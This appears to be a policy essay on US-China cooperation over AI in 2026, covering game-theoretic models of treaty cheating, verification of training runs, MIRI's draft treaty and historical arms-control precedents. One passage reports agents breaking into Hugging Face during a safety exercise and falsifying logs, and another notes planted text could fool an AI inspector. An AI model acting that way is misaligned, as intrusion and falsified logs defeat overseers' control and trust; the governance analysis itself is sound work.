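The fear of cheating is most justified in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a government that believes in the danger does not want to win by cheating, but it might still run a secret project in case the other side has one. It might also change its mind about the danger if a laboratory thought it had discovered how to control superintelligence and told the government that racing was now safe. The government would then be back in the prisoner's dilemma while its rival still thought they were in a stag hunt. An agreement would need some way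 to share such a discovery, or at least to check it.

The hardest case is a government that understands the danger and still prefers to race. A ruler who thinks foreign domination would be as bad as losing control of AI has a C of zero in Roussel and colleagues' model, and races even if the rival pauses. Japan's leaders made a comparable choice in 1941. Many of them doubted they could win a long war against the United States, but they attacked because the alternative was to give in to an American oil embargo. More evidence about the dangers of AI would not change such a ruler's mind, but a guarantee that losing the race would be tolerable might. The state that is ahead would have to give that guarantee.

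### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments had already discussed AI under Biden. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. When Biden and Xi Jinping met that November, they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting.

The talks restarted under Trump in May 2026, when he visited Beijing and the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University, citing Reuters, notes that trade negotiators now do most of the coordination. Their frequent meetings help, but this arrangement also means that AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and export controls.

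Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced the first concrete result. The White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed both in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House also announced that both governments would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China still uses "AI" in its statements.

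Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left open what counts as an incident and what each side must tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

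Triolo also explained that for the channel to work, each government would need to make its companies report serious incidents, agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them, and assign technical staff to the job. The secrecy of AI companies makes this harder. A warning that a model has escaped and broken into a bank also reveals to the rival how capable the model is, so each side has a reason to report late or say little. The channel would be most useful when an AI causes damage abroad and the victim has to decide quickly whether it was an attack.

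On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to go further and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account mentions an "action plan" for relations between the two countries in general, but no exchange of testing methods.

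Only Bessent reported the most striking result. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions at all. The understanding goes further than Biden's, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence that China accepted it is much weaker.

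The agreement's meaning is also uncertain. Bessent spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major" actions. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor. A rule covering every military decision would seem to forbid that, while a rule covering only major operations would allow it and much more. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would enforce it. Even a commander who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in a sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

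Ordinary military contacts have progressed too. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to reduce dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents is still unfinished, partly because American officials disagree about it.

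### What both governments refused to give up

In 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government publicly offered to limit its own training runs, pause development or admit the other's inspectors. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress, that the United States would keep its lead, and that the two leaders had not spent much time on the subject. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but afterwards he sounded more open to regulation. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they cost trillions of dollars in value.

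Each government also kept its main economic weapon. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its tighter rule on renting foreign data centres to Chinese firms. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule took effect on the day the two leaders met. China still exports far less of its rare earths than it did before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

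The results so far are therefore shallow forms of cooperation. The two governments have agreed to create an incident channel, they may be about to compare testing methods, and one of them has announced a limit on military uses. Bessent explained why that limit was possible when he said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to stay ahead. This is not quite right, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, but it shows that Washington is looking for agreements that don't slow the AI race. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, similarly says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States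 seems to want to manage the risks jointly and keep its advantage.

These are the agreements we would expect from governments that see a prize more clearly than a shared danger. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after Shenzhen, which is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma thinks. Xi talks much more about human control. He may be sincere, but a country six to nine months behind would benefit from a slowdown whether or not it feared AI, so Americans have reason to discount his words. He could show that he meant them by accepting a limit that also held back Chinese companies.

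Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A serious AI accident could change that by frightening both governments, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. The Moscow hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within a year. Without such a shock, the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year. They could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing and agree on which incidents the new channel covers without slowing work at any laboratory.

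## What makes an agreement on AI last

If Trump and Xi put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, no court could make either of them keep it. The same would be true of a limit on training. States can rely on such an agreement only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Whether an AI agreement is self-enforcing depends mostly on how much a party could gain by cheating before anyone noticed.

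### How repetition can enforce a promise

Suppose two countries each choose between holding back on AI and racing. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one secretly races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If they choose only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. But if they expect to choose again every year, each can hold back for as long as the other does, and race forever once the other cheats.

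Let δ be the value a country puts on next year relative to this one. Holding back every year is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Both are worth 6 when δ is 0.5, and holding back is worth more when δ is higher.

Even a patient government can fall below 0.5 if it doubts that the agreement will last. Suppose Beijing values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's but sees only an even chance that the agreement will survive the next American election. The value it puts on continued restraint falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it does better by cheating now. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, which may make other governments trust its promises on AI less.

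The threat to race in future deters cheating only if the victim can still carry it out. If a secret project won a decisive strategic advantage, the cheat might collect 5 every year, worth 5/(1 − δ) in total. That is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating, whatever δ is, and the gap grows as the cheat cares more about the future. A trade agreement can survive some cheating because the victim can raise its own tariffs next year, but an agreement to prevent superintelligence has to stop a cheat before it succeeds.

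### How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to win a prize worth 10. Keeping the deal is worth 3, and a cheat who is caught gets nothing, so cheating has the higher expected value if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding the project each month, the chance that they miss it all year is 0.95¹², or 54%, which is high enough to favor cheating.

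| Time the project needs | Chance of detection each month | Chance of success | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5% | 54% | 5.4 |
| 12 months | 20% | 7% | 0.7 |
| 3 months | 20% | 51% | 5.1 |

Inspectors need about a 10% chance each month of catching a cheat to deter a 12-month project, 33% to deter a three-month project and 70% to deter a one-month project. A 20% monthly chance would therefore deter the 12-month project but not the shorter ones.

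These figures assume that the other side can respond at once. If it needs two months to prepare sanctions or sabotage, a discovery in the last two months comes too late. With a 20% chance of detection each month, the 12-month project would then succeed 11% of the time and still not be worth attempting, but the three-month project would succeed 80% of the time.

Heavier penalties help deter cheating. If a country lost 5 when caught, the three-month project in the table would be worth about 2.7 and would no longer be worthwhile. However, heavy penalties also make false alarms more dangerous, because the other side might punish a country that had kept its word. It is safer to make cheating slow, by stopping AI well short of the dangerous level and limiting the chips a cheat could use.

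### Why states refuse inspectors

States seldom let inspectors go anywhere at any time, even though doing so could prove their honesty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspections that reveal cheating also reveal weaknesses, which the inspecting side could exploit in a war or an arms race. A workable deal has to give inspectors enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that their government would rather take advantage of what they learn than keep the deal.

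In the example above, inspectors need about a 10% chance each month of detecting a 12-month project. A deal is possible if the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a 15% chance, but not if any access that gives inspectors more than an 8% chance would expose it to attack.

Iraq shows how a state's fear of spying can undermine inspections and contribute to war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. Saddam had reason to fear the inspections, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

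Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor for a factory's exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

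In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could always reach a deal, however tempting the prize, if inspections revealed only cheating. The victim would see a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. AI may be an exception, because a long pause could slow the response. A country that had closed its laboratories and let its researchers find other work would need months to start again.

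Compliance with AI limits is also hard to inspect safely. To tell training from ordinary use, inspectors would have to look closely inside buildings where a spy could copy the model weights. But advanced AI needs large buildings and chips that only a few factories make, and outsiders can observe both without seeing any weights.

Some sceptics think better inspections would make little difference. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the status quo while China and Russia want to overturn it. But Washington and Moscow also had opposed aims when they signed major treaties in 1972 and 1987. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Supporters of the 1972 treaty on missile defences variously wanted disarmament,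 stability or an American advantage. Beijing might likewise accept a limit on AI because it was behind, and Washington because it feared an accident.

### Which checks on AI work now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is allowed, and that the country isn't doing more in secret. The main methods are at very different stages of development.

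| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts from sales and factory records | How many chips a country has, and who owns them | Works for most chips |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips | Usable within about two years |
| Power sensors and network taps | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Promising in tests, unproven at scale |
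| Features built into chips | What each chip computes | Years away |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Secret sites and banned research | Available now, but nobody knows how reliable |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Further work could probably account for most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is less certain how small a site inspectors could find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious, concluding that a state would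 find it difficult to hide a site with 100,000 chips but that nobody could completely rule it out.

A hidden site's size determines how long inspectors have to find it. Analysts measure training in floating-point operations, the calculations a chip performs, and the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ of them. At half their top speed, 100,000 H100 chips could finish such a run in about two months, while 10,000 would need about 19 months. With the payoffs used earlier, inspectors would need a 45% chance each month of finding the large site, but only a 6% chance of finding the small one. The large site would also take much longer to build, and satellites could spot the construction and the power lines. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance if they look for construction before training starts.

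The simplest checks inside a known data centre are on the chips themselves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate joint monitoring of the entrances as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. This monitoring would show whether anyone was moving chips in or out, but not what the chips were being used for.

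*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a method for identifying training from measurements that chips already report, such as power use. The method was 98.2% accurate on average across twenty ways of disguising training, but only 42.6% accurate on the hardest, which hides small updates to a model among long stretches of ordinary use. A more basic weakness is that the operator's own software reports the measurements, so a cheating operator could replay old ones.

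In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own probe to a chip's power cables. From five seconds of readings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%, but an improved detector still caught at least 98% of it. These results are very good, but they come from one chip, and inspectors would need access to the building to attach the probes.

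Another approach needs less access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The records would give inspectors raw evidence of what the cluster had done, but inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether that activity was allowed.

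Monitoring built into the chips could reveal the most. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. These include meters that count a chip's operations and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. The paper cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take four more years to become common. It adds that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on the same principle when its inspectors seal nuclear equipment.

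States already know how to use human sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and searches of financial records for suspicious chip rentals. Governments could also run sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project to see who would join. These methods could start quickly, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

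The United States and China could probably count each other's large data centres and notice new ones under construction if they cooperated now. But they could not yet be confident about what those data centres were computing unless each let the other's inspectors work inside.

### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their paper includes a full treaty text of fifteen articles. The reasoning for the treaty, given in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), resembles the stag hunt, since no state gains by building machines that escape human control, but none wants to fall behind its rivals. The treaty would last until experts could show that superintelligence was safe to build, which might take decades.

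The central rule is a limit on the size of training runs.

| Training run, in floating-point operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not build larger ones.

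To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone cheating with 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Inspectors would watch the declared clusters continuously and track new chips from the factory onwards. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor well enough.

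The most controversial articles restrict research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across many small sites. Scher and colleagues consider these restrictions necessary because better methods keep reducing the computing a model needs. They cite a threefold drop each year, and at that rate anyone could match a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train, without oversight, in five years. They think states could monitor the research because only about 5,000 technical staff work at the top AI companies. States would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

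An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the offending data centres, even in countries that had never signed. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

The enforcement articles are much stronger against other countries than against the United States and China. If American spies suspected a secret data centre in China, China could block a special inspection in the Council, and could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets such an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by giving both countries all the monitoring data and encouraging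 them to spy. But if one of them cheated, the other would have to rely on its own threats, including sabotage, much as it would under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Leaving the treaty would require a year's notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. Nobody could force China or the United States to do this, but the notice would still give the other side a year to prepare.

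### The main objections to the draft

Events have already weakened one of the draft's assumptions. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. They warned that once models could automate much AI research, a treaty would also have to control their use, which would require more intrusive inspections. A year later Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Inspectors enforcing an agreement signed now would therefore have to find out what millions of running copies of existing models were working on. None of the tested methods can show this, because they only distinguish training from use.

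Some people who also fear superintelligence object that a ban on research would slow down work on making AI safe. Researchers learn a lot about alignment by studying more capable models, and such models could do some of the research. These critics would rather continue under tight control, stopping at each stage until the evidence showed it was safe to go on. The draft calls this an irresponsible gamble, because an AI good enough to solve the hard problems of alignment might already be too dangerous to use. The disagreement is partly about how long a halt could last. If it would collapse after five years anyway, losing useful safety experiments during those years would be a serious setback.

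The treaty would also give governments new ways to monitor researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues accept that dictators could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence controlled by perhaps ten people would be a greater threat to freedom. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

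Countries that refused to sign would be a smaller problem. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could stop outsiders from training advanced AI, even if not every country joined. That is plausible while so few companies can make the chips. It would be less plausible if chipmaking spread or training needed far fewer chips, which is why the draft agreement restricts research that could lead to either.

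The largest obstacle is that neither leading government wants such a treaty. The draft acknowledges this and describes a gradual route, starting with joint declarations, secure communications and notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September would be one of these early steps, but neither government has promised to give notice of its training runs.

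### Three earlier attempts at control

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

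The Baruch Plan would have put most of the risk on the weaker side. Stalin would have had to open a secretive country to foreign inspectors and stop his own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after giving up their bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. MIRI's draft avoids both terms that Moscow rejected, since its limits would bind the United States and China at the same time and both would keep a veto. But the veto would also make those limits very hard to enforce against either country.

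The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked for longer. It limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and named the ships each country would scrap. It needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies could easily watch, so cheating would probably have been detected. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own waters.

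The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had two weaknesses that matter for AI. It limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, so navies competed in cruisers, just as AI companies might turn to any method that a training limit left out. It also fixed the balance of power as it stood in 1922, and Japan left once it wanted a larger share. The same powers never managed to limit air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. A data centre is about as easy to spot as a battleship under construction, but it can switch tasks even faster than an aircraft factory could.

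The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has lasted longest of the three. Inspectors from the IAEA plan their work around how long a cheating state would need to make a bomb. They aim to detect the diversion of bomb-ready plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, and of material that needs much more processing within a year. The system has failed at times. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

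Both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, and American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their weapons. It is therefore a good model for how the United States and China might jointly restrain other countries, but a poor one for how they might restrain each other. The naval treaty and the American-Soviet missile agreements are closer models for mutual restraint.

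Good inspections can't save an agreement after relations collapse. A year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. By then, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, states had abandoned three other treaties that had stabilised East-West competition. An AI agreement would have to survive a crisis over Taiwan, when the American and Chinese governments would be most tempted to expel inspectors and race to build more advanced AI.

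### Whether AI could help states keep an agreement

AI already helps with monitoring, since the programs that recognise AI training from power use are built with machine learning. It could also compare satellite images, electricity records and chip sales across a whole country, which would otherwise take thousands of analysts. Both sides would benefit from cheaper detection, although a side that wanted to cheat could use AI to find gaps in the monitoring.

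AI might also ease the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspector could avoid it by reporting only whether a state was complying, but states fear that the inspector would be biased or infiltrated by their rival. An AI inspector could read a company's training code and records inside a sealed computer, report "compliant" or "not compliant", and then be erased along with everything it had read. It would be a more flexible version of the sensor at the missile factory. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing cluster that both sides help to secure, which could house such an inspector.

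Both governments would first have to trust the AI inspector. Each would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in it, so they would probably need to build it together from parts both could examine. The inspected company could also try to fool it with text planted in the training code, and current models are still vulnerable to such tricks. An AI inspector would be safer as an aid to human inspectors, at least until both countries' experts had spent years trying to deceive it.

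States could use hardware to bind themselves more tightly. Scher and colleagues describe kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI chips. New chips could also need regular permission from several countries to keep running, or both countries could keep their most important data centres in a third country that could seize them. Any of these would shorten the time it takes to respond to cheating from months to days or less, which would make even a short secret project much less attractive.

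A kill switch would also be a powerful weapon. In a crisis over Taiwan, either government might shut down the other's AI for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The United States would have more to lose because it has far more computing power than China. Licences that expired slowly would be less dangerous, because they would give both sides time to talk. No switch would work on chips that a state had hidden or modified, so inspectors would still have to count chips.

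A state might also try to bind itself by giving its AI systems a firm rule against helping to break the agreement. If such systems did most of the research, they could refuse to train a banned model even when a president ordered it. To rely on that refusal, a rival would need proof that the state was running those systems, that they would refuse, and that nobody would retrain them. Checking which systems are running and whether anyone retrains them requires the same chip monitoring as a limit on training, and researchers can't yet establish with confidence that a system would refuse.

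AI could make agreements harder to keep by reducing the number of people a secret project needs. Suppose each person involved has a 0.1% chance of informing on it in any month. A project with 500 people would face a 39% monthly risk of exposure, enough to deter even the three-month project in the earlier example. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the monthly risk would fall to 2%, and a 12-month project would have a 79% chance of staying secret. Whistleblowers are among the few checks available today, and they will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research.

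## Coalitions that bind their own leader

Allies might find it easier to agree on checks that Washington and Beijing can't yet agree on. The United States and Britain have shared secret intelligence for eighty years, and a Dutch inspector in a Californian data centre would worry Washington less than a Chinese one. Democracies might therefore be able to build advanced AI together under rules that limit every member. The rules would matter most if the United States wanted to break them, but it would be far stronger than its partners, and they might be unable to stop it.

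### Why a strong state might accept limits

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate other states, abandon them, or turn its advantage into a lasting order that they accept. To build such an order, it has to restrain itself, because weaker states won't tie themselves to a power that might dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry thinks the United States went furthest in this direction. Between 1944 and 1951, it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. These institutions tied the allies to American leadership but also gave them regular ways to influence American decisions.

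A leader gains from this bargain if it expects its advantage to shrink. Suppose a leader and its allies divide benefits worth 10 in each of three decades, and that without agreed rules they waste 2 of every 10 on threats and disputes. The leader can take 6 of the remaining 8 in the first decade, but only 4 in the second and 2 in the third as its power declines. Each side ends up with 12. If they accept rules that split the full 10 evenly each decade, each side gets 15. The leader gives up 1 in the first decade and gains 4 over the next two.

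AI could reverse this reasoning by making the leader stronger over time. Suppose that without rules the leader could take 6 in the first decade, 7 in the second and all 8 in the third, for a total of 21. It would refuse an even split, but both sides would prefer rules that gave the leader 7.5 each decade, because its total would rise to 22.5 and the allies' total would rise from 3 to 7.5. In the third decade, however, the leader could get 8 by abandoning the rules, and the allies would know this from the start. The same commitment problem that makes rivals fight can therefore prevent allies from reaching a deal.

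Ikenberry compares a restrained order to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do. The losers accept the result because they haven't lost everything and may win next time. A decisive strategic advantage would be like winning an election and being able to cancel all later ones. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly, because their politics are open and other governments can see decisions coming and lobby against them. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, a proposed general guarantee of security failed mainly because the states could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on Tsar Alexander's personal and eccentric views.

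### Whether limits hold when they hurt

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) doubts that institutions can limit a hegemon at all. He reasons that an institution either serves a strong state or is independent of it, and that an independent institution can't bind that state. Henry Nau quotes this reasoning in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters between Jervis, Nau and Schweller. Schweller thinks the allies tolerated American power after the Cold War because they shared American goals and trusted American intentions. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also sees institutions as a result of peace. According to India's World, he argues that great powers kept the peace after 1945 by accommodating each other, and that the Western institutions followed from those settlements.

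Realists can point to several occasions when the United States dropped a rule that had become burdensome. In August 1971 Richard Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, the main US commitment in the postwar monetary system, without consulting them. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

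Robert Jervis concedes in the exchange that an institution rarely stops a great power at the moment of decision. He thinks its influence comes earlier, by changing what governments want and are able to do. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met its needs for security and status, so no later German leader has had any to use. Similarly, keeping half of a joint AI project's computers abroad would leave a president less to seize. A promise not to seize the project does little to stop a president who has already decided to do so.

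Schweller proposed a test. If Jervis is right, states should depart from institutional rules less often over time, even when the hegemon is declining. Recent American behaviour fits Schweller's view better. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) describes how both Trump administrations withdrew from UN bodies and from climate and human-rights instruments, and the second dismantled the American aid agency in 2025. NATO, however, has outlived the Soviet threat by decades. For AI, it is safest to assume that American self-restraint will last while it requires little sacrifice, so a coalition should try to make breaking the rules damaging to American interests.

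### How Intelsat worked

The United States once shared control of a new technology that it could have built alone. In the early 1960s it led the world in communications satellites, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race. His government feared that the telephone company AT&T, left to itself, would build a system serving only rich countries, which would do nothing to win over the developing world. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat.

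Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat's founders divided power. Members invested in the system and received satellite service, a return on their money and free access to the technology. Their votes depended on their expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, which helped the United States because of its calls to places such as Hawaii. The United States began with just over 60% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

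For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it had to win over at least one European country. If members could not agree within 60 days on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

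These arrangements were explicitly temporary. American negotiators wanted control during the early years, when members would choose the type of satellite, and accepted less influence later in exchange. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems.

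The Soviet Union launched a rival called Intersputnik in 1971, but it stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables hurt Intelsat's business more. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to court developing countries, and members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

Intelsat supports Ikenberry's argument, because the United States traded future influence for early agreement and then kept its word. But it was an easy test, because the American armed forces had their own satellites and a majority on Intelsat's board would not have let anyone dominate the world. Everyone also expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade over AGI if it expects its dominance to grow.

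### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants one project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, since the first project to build AGI might in practice become the world's government. He offers the plan tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong.

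Nine countries would found the coalition. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project only with its permission, and would have to show that they weren't giving the model the ability to automate much AI research. That limit is about twice the size of the largest training runs of 2025. It is a thousand times higher than the limit in the draft treaty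 from MIRI, which wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence, while MacAskill wants to control who builds it.

Three physical safeguards would protect the other founders from the United States. Half of the project's data centres would be outside American territory. Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed.

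Countries that stayed out of the project but stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a small share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

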